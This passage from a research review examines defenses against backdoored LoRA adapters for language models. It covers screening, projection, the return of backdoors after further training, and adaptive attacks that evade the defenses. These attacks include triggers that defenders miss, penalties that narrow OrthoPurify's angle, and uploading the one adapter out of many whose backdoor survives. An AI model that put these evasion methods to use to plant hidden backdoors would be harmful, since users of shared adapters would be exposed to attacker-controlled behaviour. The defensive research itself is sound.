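They tested the output filter on six ways of writing the same malicious command. A list of known bad strings missed two of the six, one that encoded the command and one that replaced the domain name with a numeric address. A filter that decodes the text and looks for patterns such as "download, then execute" caught all six and flagged no clean answers. They recommend the screening stage but don't measure how well it works together with projection.

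*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) monitors the numbers that A passes to B and rejects any prompt that makes them spike at a few tokens. Across 75 backdoored adapters, it rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts and passed 96.6% of clean ones. It has been suggested as a gate, but it judges prompts, so using it to screen an adapter before loading would require a prompt that contains the trigger. At run time, it would reject about 3% of legitimate requests and leave the adapter's other answers unchanged.

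Detectors based on weight statistics do judge whole adapters. The one from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues needs a labeled set for each new model family, and they used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. It made no errors on its test adapters, but only 50 of those were clean, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. If 1% of the adapters on a hub were poisoned, a 6% rate would produce about six false alarms for every real backdoor, so most of the adapters sent for sanitizing would be clean.

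A false alarm costs the user some skill, while a miss leaves a working backdoor in place. When none of the probe phrases resembled the trigger, Lelle's behavioral detector caught 83–87% of poisoned adapters with no false alarms, in a set of 34 adapters. Suppose that 1% of adapters are poisoned, the detector misses 15% of those and never raises a false alarm, and projection always works. Let C be the cost of the lost skill and L the cost of a backdoor that goes unnoticed. Screening first then costs, on average,

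0.01 × (0.15L + 0.85C),

while sanitizing every adapter costs C. Sanitizing everything is cheaper only if L is more than about 660 times C. If 10% of adapters are poisoned, the ratio falls to about 60.

Either ratio is plausible for a system that executes the model's commands, where a backdoor could give an attacker control of a server and sanitizing might make replies wordier. Screening first makes more sense for a chatbot that summarizes recipes. Users can also choose not to load the adapter, though Obidov and colleagues point out that discarding flagged adapters means losing a useful one with each false alarm. Sanitizing reduces that loss only if much of the skill survives. Discarding the short-reply adapter would have lost little more skill than projection did, and it would have removed any backdoor for certain.

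### The share of the gain that survives

What a user needs to know is how much of the adapter's improvement over the base model remains:

share kept = (sanitized score − base score) / (adapter score − base score).

It is 100% if the edit costs nothing and 0% if the user might as well have loaded no adapter. It can exceed 100% if the poison was hurting the skill. The formula also works for measures where lower is better, because both differences change sign. Applied to Fu and Gao's tests of trigger-difference projection, it gives:

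| Test | Base model | With adapter | After projection | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required header | 0% | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| Log of perplexity, same adapter | 3.20 | 2.10 | 2.56 | 59% |
| Reply length, clean adapter | 141 characters | 56 | 119 | 25% |
| Multiple choice | 38.7% | 41.3% | 38.3% | Not meaningful |

The multiple-choice result gives no useful estimate of the share of the gain kept, because the adapter's gain was too small to distinguish from chance and dividing by a gain close to zero magnifies the noise. A reliable estimate requires a test on which the adapter clearly beats the base model, and enough prompts. Even for the header, where the gain was as large as possible, 43 correct answers out of 50 are compatible with a true share between about 74% and 93%.

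Few published results show how much of an adapter's gain over the base model survives sanitizing. The Safe LoRA results do. On Llama-2 with the mixed data, the method kept about 95% of the gain in summary quality. Kim and colleagues report losses below 1% for NEEDLE, but they measured them on general benchmarks and relative to the backdoored model. Huo and colleagues found that LoRA-Patch changed the math accuracy of clean adapters by less than two points, but they don't give the base model's accuracy. Yang and colleagues often saw clean scores rise, in one case from 107.7 to 130.1 on image captions, but they also omit the score without the update.

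A defender doesn't need to know the trigger to measure how much legitimate skill survives sanitizing, because the uploader advertises the task. Each advertised behavior needs its own test, since one edit to one adapter preserved 86% of its headers but only 59% of its improvement in predicting the reference answers.

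## Does the backdoor return when a sanitized adapter is trained further?

People often train a downloaded adapter further, for example on company documents or customer chats. Fu and Gao found that five poisoned examples could restore a backdoor that projection had reduced to an ASR of 0%. They call this reactivation.

### The reactivation test

Fu and Gao merge the sanitized adapter into the base model and attach a fresh rank-8 adapter. They train the fresh adapter on five examples that pair the trigger with the malicious output, and measure ASR after each epoch (one pass through the five examples). They do the same to the clean base model as a control, because the same training can plant a new backdoor in a clean model. The relevant measure is therefore how much faster the old backdoor returns in the sanitized model than a new one forms in the clean model.

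The table gives results for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The loss is the average over the first epoch, and a low loss means the model already assigned high probability to the malicious answers.

| Starting point | ASR before training | ASR after 1 epoch | ASR after 2 epochs | First-epoch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no adapter | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Clean adapter (1,000 examples) | 0% | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |
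| Trigger-difference projection | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Two-sided projection, top singular directions | 0% | 97.2% | 100% | 0.685 |
| Two-sided projection, trigger-difference directions | 0% | 91.7% | 100% | 0.480 |
| Rewritten NEEDLE | 58.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.080 |
| Rewritten LoRA-Patch | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.235 |

A loss of 0.399 means the model typically assigns each token of the malicious answer a probability of 67%, compared with 10% at the base model's loss of 2.270. Projection had stopped the model from printing the command but left it close to doing so. After a third epoch, ASR was 100% for every starting point in the table.

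Pruning did no better than projection, with the attack success rate at 100% after one epoch whether Fu and Gao had removed the least active rank components, the most trigger-sensitive ones or the top singular direction. Rounding the projected B matrices to 2 bits per weight, which might have erased small remnants of the backdoor, still gave 91.7%. Projected adapters for the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models also reached 100% in one epoch. For an adapter that inserts phishing text, the projected version reached 100% and the base model, used as a clean control, reached 25%, so the control does not always stay at zero.

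The NEEDLE and LoRA-Patch rows again refer to Fu and Gao's rewritten versions. A defender could keep using Huo and colleagues' original run-time patch after retraining.

Reactivation also occurs outside LoRA. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that sanitized models regained their backdoors after brief retraining, whichever of the tested methods had been used, while clean models did not acquire them. Fu and Gao write that the OrthoPurify paper measured ASR only before any further training, but Yang and colleagues did retrain sanitized LLaVA models, using 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models sanitized by either of two pruning methods recovered a high ASR with as few as 50 examples, while ASR rose substantially more slowly after OrthoPurify. Yang and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch, but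 that conclusion needs a clean model as a control, which their comparison lacks.

### Why one epoch is enough

Fu and Gao give a theorem for the case in which someone continues to train the same B and A. The defender has replaced B by (I − uuᵀ)B and left A alone. On a triggered prompt, A therefore still passes the same r numbers, a, to B. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for B has a part along the erased direction u equal to

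β · mean[(uᵀg)aᵀ],

where the mean is over the poisoned examples. The model no longer produces the payload, so uᵀg is generally not zero, and the first training step starts to rebuild what the projection erased.

Suppose β = 2, a = (3, 0) and uᵀg = −0.5. The gradient along u is (−3, 0). One step of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 puts (0.03, 0) back into B, and the triggered output along u rises from 0 to 2 × 0.03 × 3 = 0.18. If the defender had also edited A so that the trigger produced only a = (1, 0), the same step would raise that output to 0.02. The regrowth depends on the square of A's response to the trigger, which is a good reason to edit both A and B.

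The theorem guarantees only that the gradient along u isn't zero, which is also true of a fresh adapter on a clean model. The size of that gradient is more informative. Fu and Gao found that u accounted for 3.5% of the gradient's energy on average, about 31 times the share expected of a random direction in the 896-dimensional output space. They don't report this figure for the clean base model, whose gradient may also be unusually large along u because the attacker found u by training from that same model.

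The reactivation test works differently because merging leaves no separate A matrix to respond to the trigger. The fresh adapter's head start comes from the part of the update that sanitizing did not remove. Removing one output direction left 58% of the trigger response, which is the norm of the change in the adapter's output when a trigger is added. The remaining change was too weak to produce the command, but it pushed the model partway there, so the fresh adapter had to supply only the difference.

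In one comparison, editing A as well as B seemed to add little. After five rounds of projection on B alone, 18.0% of the trigger response remained and first-epoch ASR was 16.7%. After five rounds on both A and B, 16.9% of the response remained and first-epoch ASR was 8.3%. The two ASRs differ by one of the 12 test prompts.

### How much must the defender remove?

Fu and Gao repeated the two-sided projection for up to six rounds, each time removing one more direction from each side. The original update had a norm of 4.38.

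| Rounds | Trigger response left | Norm of the update | Perplexity | ASR after 1 epoch | First-epoch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 3.46 | 23.56 | 100% | 0.424 |
| 2 | 36.6% | 2.93 | 23.71 | 100% | 0.883 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 2.51 | 23.60 | 75.0% | 1.236 |
| 4 | 22.7% | 2.14 | 23.88 | 41.7% | 1.558 |
| 5 | 16.9% | 1.77 | 24.01 | 8.3% | 1.770 |
| 6 | 12.4% | 1.38 | 24.06 | 0% | 1.978 |

The percentages are norms, so in terms of energy the trigger response falls from 34% to 1.5%. After a second epoch, ASR was 100% in every row. (In a separate test on 50 prompts, a single round left first-epoch ASR at 48.7%, so the exact thresholds probably vary between adapters.)

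The update also shrinks from one row to the next, but two controls show that the speed of the backdoor's return depends on the update's direction rather than its size. In one, Fu and Gao randomly rotated the poisoned B, which scrambled the output directions but preserved the norm of 4.38, larger than that of any projected adapter. After one epoch, ASR was 0% and the loss was close to the base model's. In the other, they added random noise to the poisoned adapter until its norm was 10.09, the same as their clean adapter's. After one epoch, ASR was 100%, compared with 0% for the clean adapter.

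Removing the adapter's head start in relearning the backdoor required removing most of the adapter. After six rounds, the update kept about 10% of its energy, and the model's perplexity on benign answers was 24.06, compared with 24.59 with no adapter. Deleting the adapter gives the same resistance to reactivation at almost the same perplexity.

### Removing six directions and refilling them

Dual-subspace erasure, one of two remedies Fu and Gao propose, removes six output and six input directions in one pass instead of six rounds. They run the 84 prompts from their trigger-difference method once. For each matrix, they find the six main directions in which B's output changes and the six main directions in which A's output changes. They then remove the first set from B's output and stop A from responding to inputs that produce the second, which leaves a rank-8 update with at most two directions.

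Their second remedy, benign subspace anchoring, is the refilling from a clean reference described earlier. It removes the part of the reference's output that overlaps with the two surviving directions, then adds the reference's six largest singular directions.

Clean directions can help because they make the malicious answer less likely at the start, and training has to overcome that first. If G is the gradient of the poisoned examples' loss at the base model's weights, adding a clean update ΔW changes that loss by approximately ⟨G, ΔW⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. This change was evidently positive for the clean adapter, since its first-epoch loss was 3.020, compared with 2.270 for the base model.

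To check that the directions mattered here too, Fu and Gao multiplied each of the clean adapter's B matrices by a random rotation or reflection Q, which leaves all singular values and norms unchanged. Because Q and −Q are equally likely, the average of ⟨G, QΔW⟩ is exactly zero, and with hundreds of output dimensions, individual values stay close to zero. The loss fell to 2.309, and second-epoch ASR rose from 41.7% to 100%.

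The next table uses 50 prompts and three random seeds for ASR.

| Starting point | ASR after 1 epoch | ASR after 2 epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no adapter | 0% | 100% | 24.59 |
| Six directions removed on both sides | 0% | 100% | 24.11 |
| Refilled from a clean reference | 1.3% | 43.3% | 6.54 |
| Clean adapter alone (1,000 examples) | 0% | 42.0% | 6.12 |
| Refilled from a 100-example reference | 5.3% | 81.3% | 6.92 |
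| Clean adapter alone (100 examples) | 6.7% | 76.0% | 6.68 |

On the original 12 prompts, refilling gave a second-epoch ASR of 25%, compared with 41.7% for the clean adapter. The difference is only two prompts, and it disappears in the larger test. It also depended on using the real trigger to choose the directions. Using polite suffixes instead gave 41.7%, the same as the clean adapter.

The refilled adapters behave almost exactly like the clean ones because they consist mostly of the clean adapters' weights. The suspect adapter keeps about 9% of its original energy and supplies only about 2% of the energy in the finished update. With both sizes of reference, adding it made perplexity slightly worse than using the clean adapter alone. A defender who has a good reference for the task would do better to use only the reference. Refilling would make sense if the suspect adapter's two surviving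 directions held a skill that the reference lacked, but none of these tests measures that.

Neither remedy works equally well in every setting. On InternLM2.5-1.8B, removing six directions on each side raised the first-epoch loss from 0.16 to 1.63, but ASR still reached 100% after one epoch. Fu and Gao suggest that this model is harder because it combines three attention matrices into one, so they share a single rank-8 update. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, refilling kept first-epoch ASR at 0% for every kind of trigger they tried. After the second epoch, ASR was 50% for natural phrases and for triggers placed at the start or middle of a prompt, and 100% for a trigger based on grammar and for triggers that require two separate clauses.

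### Who would supply the poisoned examples?

To reactivate the backdoor, an attacker must get poisoned examples into the training data after the defender has sanitized the adapter. Anyone who can do that can also backdoor a clean model, which took only one more epoch on the same five examples than reactivating the old backdoor.

That head start could matter when the attacker has little control over the later training. Suppose a company trains for one epoch on customer chats, and an attacker posing as a customer has slipped in five messages. If the results carried over, a sanitized model would acquire the backdoor and a clean one would not. But Fu and Gao trained only on the five poisoned examples. Among thousands of ordinary chats, five poisoned ones might affect neither model, or they might implant the backdoor only in the sanitized one. Mixing the poisoned examples with clean data would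 be a more realistic test.

The test is still a useful measure of how completely a method removes a backdoor, whatever the threat. It is less useful as the periodic reactivation audit that Fu and Gao recommend, because an audit needs examples of the trigger and its payload. Someone who only has polite suffixes could train on an invented backdoor and measure how easily the model learns it, but the result may be weak evidence about the real one.

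### Can clean training bring a backdoor back?

If ordinary fine-tuning were enough to bring the backdoor back, many more users would be at risk. Fu and Gao's reactivation runs all use poisoned examples, so evidence about ordinary fine-tuning has to come from related cases.

The closest result is that further training can activate a dormant attack. In *All-in-One* (2026), full fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, activated an attack planted in Llama-3.1-8B, while fine-tuning on a set of coding instructions barely did. The attacker had prepared that model in advance, so this isn't evidence about whether a backdoor returns after a defender has projected it out.

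Research on unlearning, which trains a model to forget certain content, offers an analogy. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) studies "benign relearning", in which fine-tuning on loosely related, harmless data brings back what a model had supposedly forgotten. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites a case where training on subjects such as chemistry restored unlearned knowledge about business. It attributes the effect largely to syntax, because harmless text with sentence structure similar to the forgotten text's changes the weights in similar directions. A clean data set full of installation commands could likewise strengthen the shell command that Fu and Gao's backdoor uses as its payload. But if the data didn't contain the trigger, training on it would not link the command to the trigger again.

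The recovery is often incomplete. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on WikiText and found that their accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and cyberattacks stayed well below the original model's. So clean data could in principle revive a backdoor, but there is no direct evidence that this happens to a projected adapter. Anyone with a known backdoor could easily check this by repeating the reactivation test with clean examples and measuring ASR on the original trigger.

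### Why clean LoRA training doesn't remove a backdoor

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, give reasons to doubt that further clean training would erase whatever a projection left behind. They put backdoors into the full weights of BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA models, then trained them on clean text-classification data. The triggers were the rare word "mn" and a fixed sentence about a 3D movie. The table gives ASR after clean training on movie-review sentiment. RoRA is their modified version of LoRA.

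| Model | Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% |
| BERT | Sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 10.5% |
| RoBERTa | Rare word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 17.1% |
| LLaMA | Rare word | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA | Sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 11.9% |

LoRA fine-tuning never brought the attack success rate below 84% on any of the three tasks. Full fine-tuning reached a lower rate on sentiment but left it at 98% or more on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical.

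It is tempting to blame LoRA's low rank, but Luong and Chen argue that the updates are mainly too weak and point in unhelpful directions. For a single linear classifier, they show that clean training overrides the trigger once the update's scaling factor exceeds

s* = ρ_bd/(ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ_pre/σ_Δ.

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the frozen weights and of the unscaled update BA. The three ρ's are strengths between 0 and 1. ρ_bd is how hard the trigger pushes toward the attacker's label, ρ_cl is how hard the update pushes toward the correct one, and ρ_tr limits how much the trigger can disturb that second push. (In the paper's statement ρ_bd is only a lower limit on the trigger's push, but the guarantee needs the actual value.)

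If σ_pre = 20, σ_Δ = 1, ρ_bd = 0.3, ρ_cl = 0.4 and ρ_tr = 0.1, the update would need a scaling factor above 20, ten times the β = 2 in Fu and Gao's adapters. Standard LoRA tends to miss the threshold because its singular values were far below those of the frozen weights and because the poisoned models already did fairly well on the clean task, which left the update little to learn. When Luong and Chen scaled up a finished LoRA on LLaMA, ASR stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply, roughly as the formula predicts. Very large factors, such as 128, also reduced clean accuracy.

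RoRA is designed to meet the condition during training. It randomly drops 10% of the frozen weights so that the update has to learn the task itself, penalizes overlap with the frozen weights' singular directions, and finally scales the update until its largest singular value matches theirs. It was much less effective on CoLA with the sentence trigger, where ASR was still 60% on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa.

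How far this applies to a sanitized adapter depends on how the user continues training. Merging the adapter puts any leftover backdoor into the frozen weights, as in Luong and Chen's experiments, and a new LoRA trained on clean data would probably leave it there. Continuing to train the original B and A can directly change the update that contains the backdoor, so their argument no longer applies.

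Training the backdoored modules directly on clean data doesn't reliably remove the backdoor either. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored modules of Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,000 clean question-answering examples, ASR fell to 7% or less for five of six attacks, but for one of those five the score on clean questions also fell, from 83.6 to 8.7. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) studies a backdoor that reveals the user's fine-tuning data, and the extracted text matched that data more closely as clean training went on from one epoch to ten. The backdoor survived the training, though part of the rise must come from the model memorizing more of the data.

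A defender can also train against a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor with a known trigger in poisoned Qwen3-8B agents, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the attacker's trigger came to set off the defender's planted action instead. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. When this training taught the model to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's attack success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.

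Even then, some middle layers still represented the original trigger in an agent that had stopped acting on it. Huang and colleagues did not retrain these agents on poisoned examples, so it isn't known whether such traces help an attacker restore the backdoor as much as what remains after projection does.

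## Do these defenses hold against attackers who anticipate them?

These defenses follow fixed, published rules, often with released code. An attacker can apply the same rule to a poisoned adapter, check whether the backdoor survives, and adjust the training until it does. In most of the experiments above, researchers trained a backdoor in a standard way and then applied the defense, so the results show only how well it works against attackers who don't anticipate it.

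An attacker may be able to beat a defense without any special technique, by training many adapters and uploading only one whose backdoor survives. If a defense stops 95% of backdoors and its failures are independent across training runs, an attacker who trains 20 adapters has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance that at least one backdoor survives. Results do vary between runs. When Lelle used 22 poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 69% over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

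Keeping a defense's details secret may not help much. In trigger-difference projection, for example, the attacker doesn't need to know which polite suffixes the defender will use, because most suffixes give nearly the same direction.

### What a fair test requires

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defense and trains against it. The attacker should target the exact procedure, with the settings a defender would use. A more complicated backdoor is a weaker test if it wasn't trained against the defense.

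The backdoor also has to work before the defender edits the adapter. If the attack success rate (ASR) is already 0%, finding 0% afterward is not evidence that the defense works. A failed attack can still be informative if it shows that evading the defense destroys the backdoor, but showing this takes a series of attacks of increasing strength. Researchers should also report how well the adapter does its advertised task, because few people will download one that does it badly.

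### Attacks on the dominant direction

Trigger-difference projection assumes that a backdoor depends on one dominant output direction in each matrix. Fu and Gao tried several ways to violate this assumption on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Attack | ASR before projection | ASR after | Drop in the norm of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five triggers with five payloads | 62.9% on 240 queries | 0% | 21.6% |
| Two triggers with unrelated payloads | 75% (shell command), 100% (phishing text) | 0% for both | 21.5% |
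| Occasional removal of the top direction during training | 100% on the training trigger, 17.5% on 240 queries | 0% | 12.3% |
| Frequent removal of the top direction during training | 0% | – | – |
| Ten conflicting payloads | 0% | – | – |

Projection defeated all three attacks that had a working backdoor. The test with unrelated payloads paired a shell command with a paragraph of Chinese phishing text. A single direction accounted for 81% of the measured variation and the next for only 10%, and deleting the larger one stopped both payloads. If each payload had needed its own direction, deleting one direction should have left the other payload working. Fu and Gao suggest that the deleted direction switches the model from its normal answer to a memorized one, whatever the memorized text is. Both payloads may also have depended on B's strongest output, which the method tends to find in any adapter.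 Under either explanation, adding payloads is a poor way to evade the projection.

Removing the top direction during training is the only one of these attacks that targets the projection itself. Doing this occasionally made the adapter less dependent on one direction, since projection later removed about 23% of B's energy, compared with 38% for the adapter with five payloads. But the backdoor still needed that direction, possibly because training rebuilds a deleted direction between removals, much as a few poisoned examples can rebuild one after sanitizing.

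In the last two attacks in the table, the adapters never learned their backdoors, so these results prove little about the defense. Perhaps a backdoor can't form without a dominant direction, or a rank-8 adapter for such a small model couldn't learn one under those training conditions. Removing the dominant direction occasionally was too weak to evade the projection, and removing it frequently destroyed the backdoor. Fu and Gao report no results for the frequencies in between, which a determined attacker would try.

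A backdoor can also survive without any attempt at evasion. Projection failed to remove the backdoor from an ordinary poisoned adapter for Spark-X2.6-4B, so the attacker needed no extra skill on that model and did not have to make the backdoor less reliable.

### Triggers that are not suffixes

Fu and Gao also tested triggers that don't appear as a short string at the end of the prompt. They still used polite suffixes to find the directions to remove, as a defender who knew nothing about the trigger would. The adapters in these tests were all for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

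| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after removing one direction | ASR after removing six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code comment at the end | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Natural business phrases | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clause at the start or in the middle | 83.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Sentence style (double negatives) | 100% | 54.2% | 0% |
| Two clauses together, less strict training | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two clauses together, strict training | 25% | 0% | 0% |

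The sentence-style backdoor kept more than half of its attack success rate (ASR) after rank-1 projection, although the tests are small (an ASR of 54.2% would be 13 successes in 24 queries). Fu and Gao conclude that this backdoor uses several directions. Poor measurement of the direction doesn't explain the result, because the direction found with polite suffixes had a median cosine similarity of 0.93 with B's strongest output, slightly higher than the 0.92 for the ordinary code comment.

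A defender couldn't have predicted the failure from B's singular values either. The median ratio of the second value to the first was 0.70 for the sentence-style adapter and 0.67 for the code comment. The ratio was highest, at 0.71, for the clause at the start or in the middle, and projection nearly eliminated that backdoor.

The attacker used a sentence-style trigger, the double negative, and the backdoor still worked on every test prompt before the defense was applied. The effect of this choice of trigger on the adapter's skill is unknown. Double negatives also occur in ordinary writing, so legitimate users might set off the backdoor by accident and expose it.

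The two-clause triggers are weaker tests than they appear. With less strict training, the model learned to take a shortcut, printing the payload for 91.7% of prompts that contained only the second clause. Fu and Gao added more clean examples that contained just one clause, which eliminated these false activations but reduced the backdoor's attack success rate to 25%. Requiring both clauses therefore made the backdoor much less reliable, at least on this small model.

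Removing six directions stopped every backdoor in the table, but it deletes most of a rank-8 adapter. No attacker in these tests optimized against that version of the defense. An attacker can also choose a higher rank, and removing six directions from a rank-32 update could leave 26. Lelle's results suggest that an attacker loses little by raising the rank. With 25 poisoned examples, ASR averaged 52.8% at rank 8 and reached 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on clean prompts stayed between 95.4% and 96.6%. A defender would therefore have to choose how many directions to remove from each adapter without being able to measure its ASR.

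### Closing the gap to the clean reference

OrthoPurify relies on a wide angle between a backdoor's directions and those of clean training. Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who adds a training penalty that narrows this angle, and the attack success rate stayed above 91% at the default threshold of 50 degrees. Lowering the threshold to 20 degrees reduced it to 0%.

Narrowing the angle did not reduce the adapter's skill. The backdoored model's caption score was 112.7 without the penalty and between 117.9 and 125.4 with penalties that left the backdoor working. The attack success rate before the defense fell only from 100% to between 93.8% and 99.2%. The stricter threshold, however, lowered the caption score by an average of 3.4 points across the five working attacks that used the penalty.

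Yang and colleagues conclude that the attacker faces an unavoidable trade-off, because the backdoor collapsed once the penalty became too strong. The tests support this only for one attack on one captioning model. The backdoor collapsed between penalties of 0.27 and 0.28, and a change this abrupt could partly reflect chance in the training run. An attacker could repeat the run and might get a different result.

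The defender also may not know that the attacker has narrowed the angle and that the stricter threshold is needed, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. The safest policy is to use 20 degrees for every adapter, but Yang and colleagues tested clean models only at 50 degrees, so the effect of the stricter threshold on clean models is unknown.

The other adaptive attack, which penalized the update's largest singular values, was much less successful, with ASR at 7.6% or less after the defense. OrthoPurify also reduced ASR from 99.8% to 0% when an attack used three different target phrases. It also worked against an attacker who had trained on a noisy copy of the released weights, but that attacker knew less than usual, not more as an adaptive attacker would.

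### Keeping the refusal direction in place

LoRA-Patch relies on a change that backdoor training tends to make to the model's refusal direction. Huo and colleagues tested the defense on adapters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct they had trained to keep this direction close to the base model's. The table gives averages over five kinds of trigger, with accuracy measured on GSM8K math problems.

| Attacker | ASR before patch | ASR after patch | Accuracy before patch | Accuracy after patch |
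|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.0% | 35.4% | 71.4% | 70.6% |
| Adaptive | 79.2% | 62.2% | 72.7% | 72.0% |

This is a fair test, because the attacker targeted the quantity that the defense uses and the backdoors worked before patching. The patch still helped against all five triggers, but its average relative reduction in ASR fell from 56% to 21%. The adaptive training did not lower the backdoors' average reliability or the average math accuracy. Huo and colleagues tried only one strength of adaptive training, so a different setting might weaken the patch further.

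The patch's formula suggests that one reason for the loss is amplified noise. If the attacker keeps the adapted model's refusal direction nearly identical to the base model's, the part perpendicular to the base direction is small and mostly noise. The patch still rescales this part to a fixed length, so it pushes just as hard along it. The larger push along the base direction stays the same, so this probably explains only part of the loss.

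A defender could respond by steering more strongly. For an ordinary adapter with a fixed-word trigger, the strongest setting tested lowered ASR to 10.1%, but it also reduced math accuracy to 66.3%, from 71.3% without the patch. Huo and colleagues did not report results for this setting against the adaptive attacker.

### A safety subspace computed from public weights

No one seems to have tested Safe LoRA or CSULoRA against an attacker who anticipates them. Hsu and colleagues use "attack" to mean fine-tuning on data with harmful examples, and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues mixed 5% unsafe examples into ordinary training data. These tests show how the methods handle damaged refusals, but not how they handle an adapter trained to get past them. Attackers who use triggered backdoors may not need to adapt, since several existing attacks survived Safe LoRA without modification.

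Safe LoRA and CSULoRA both assume that weight differences between public models show which updates are safe. They use only the adapter and two models that anyone can download, so an attacker can calculate the defender's edit exactly before uploading. Safe LoRA's released code has a default threshold of 0.5, so an attacker can also work out which layers a defender using that default will edit. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues designed CSULoRA to need no tuning, which is convenient for the defender but makes the result entirely predictable.

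CSULoRA's penalties depend only on how an update's energy is divided among the four blocks, so making the whole update larger doesn't make the correction any stronger. In the earlier example, the fully aligned block held 10% of the energy, and the method cut the non-aligned block to 23% of its size. If the fully aligned block instead holds 70% and the other three hold 10% each, each of those three has a penalty of 0.10/0.75 = 0.13 and keeps 88% of its size.

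Nobody seems to have measured how much skill or attack success an adapter would lose if an attacker kept its harmful update mostly inside the estimated safety subspace. The loss could be small, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that the top alignment directions matter to both math and harmful updates, and the adapter's skill and the harm may both be able to use them. This could be tested directly by training adapters under this restriction and comparing their skill and attack success rate with those of ordinary poisoned adapters, before and after the defense.

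### When the defender doesn't know the trigger

NEEDLE requires the defender to know the trigger, so the simplest way to evade it is to use one that the defender doesn't find. In Lelle's experiments, an adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B whose trigger was a citation of one RFC (an internet standard) responded to other RFC citations 96% of the time on average, but to similar citations of other standards, such as ISO, only 17% of the time. A defender who correctly suspected a citation but tried the wrong kind would usually see normal behavior.

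The model can also learn a different trigger from the one the attacker intended. Llama 3.2 1B, trained with the same phrase, learned to respond to prefixes that began with the lowercase word "per". Average ASR was 90% for these prefixes and 5% for others. A trigger this common would be easier for a defender to find, and legitimate users might also set it off.

Lelle also tried a longer trigger made of common English words. With 25 poisoned examples, its average ASR was 79%, compared with 100% for the RFC phrase, while accuracy on clean prompts stayed between 94% and 97%. No other category of probe phrase activated the backdoor, and one of Lelle's two behavioral detection statistics failed completely. The longer trigger was therefore harder to find but about 20 percentage points less reliable. That gap might be smaller in a larger model, since Qwen 2.5 7B learned the RFC backdoor from fewer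 poisoned examples.

Knowing one trigger may not be enough if an adapter has several. The direction NEEDLE removes seems to represent mainly the payload, so removing it might also stop an unknown trigger that leads to the same payload. Stopping a different payload would probably require removing another direction. Kim and colleagues tested their six attacks separately, which leaves this question open.

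### An attack designed for public adapters

In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed an attack for shared adapters, called CBA, and tested it on six public ones. They report that CBA has a high attack success rate and resists existing defenses, including detection, better than earlier attacks did. On four of the adapters, it also reduced accidental activations of the backdoor by 50–70%. This makes screening harder, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger relies on probe prompts that activate the backdoor by accident.

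CBA's results suggest that a defense that works on standard backdoors may not stop ones designed for adapters. But CBA dates from December 2025, and trigger-difference projection, OrthoPurify, NEEDLE and LoRA-Patch were published in 2026, so its reported resistance isn't evidence of whether they would stop it. Researchers could test this by applying each method to CBA adapters and measuring ASR and task skill before and after.
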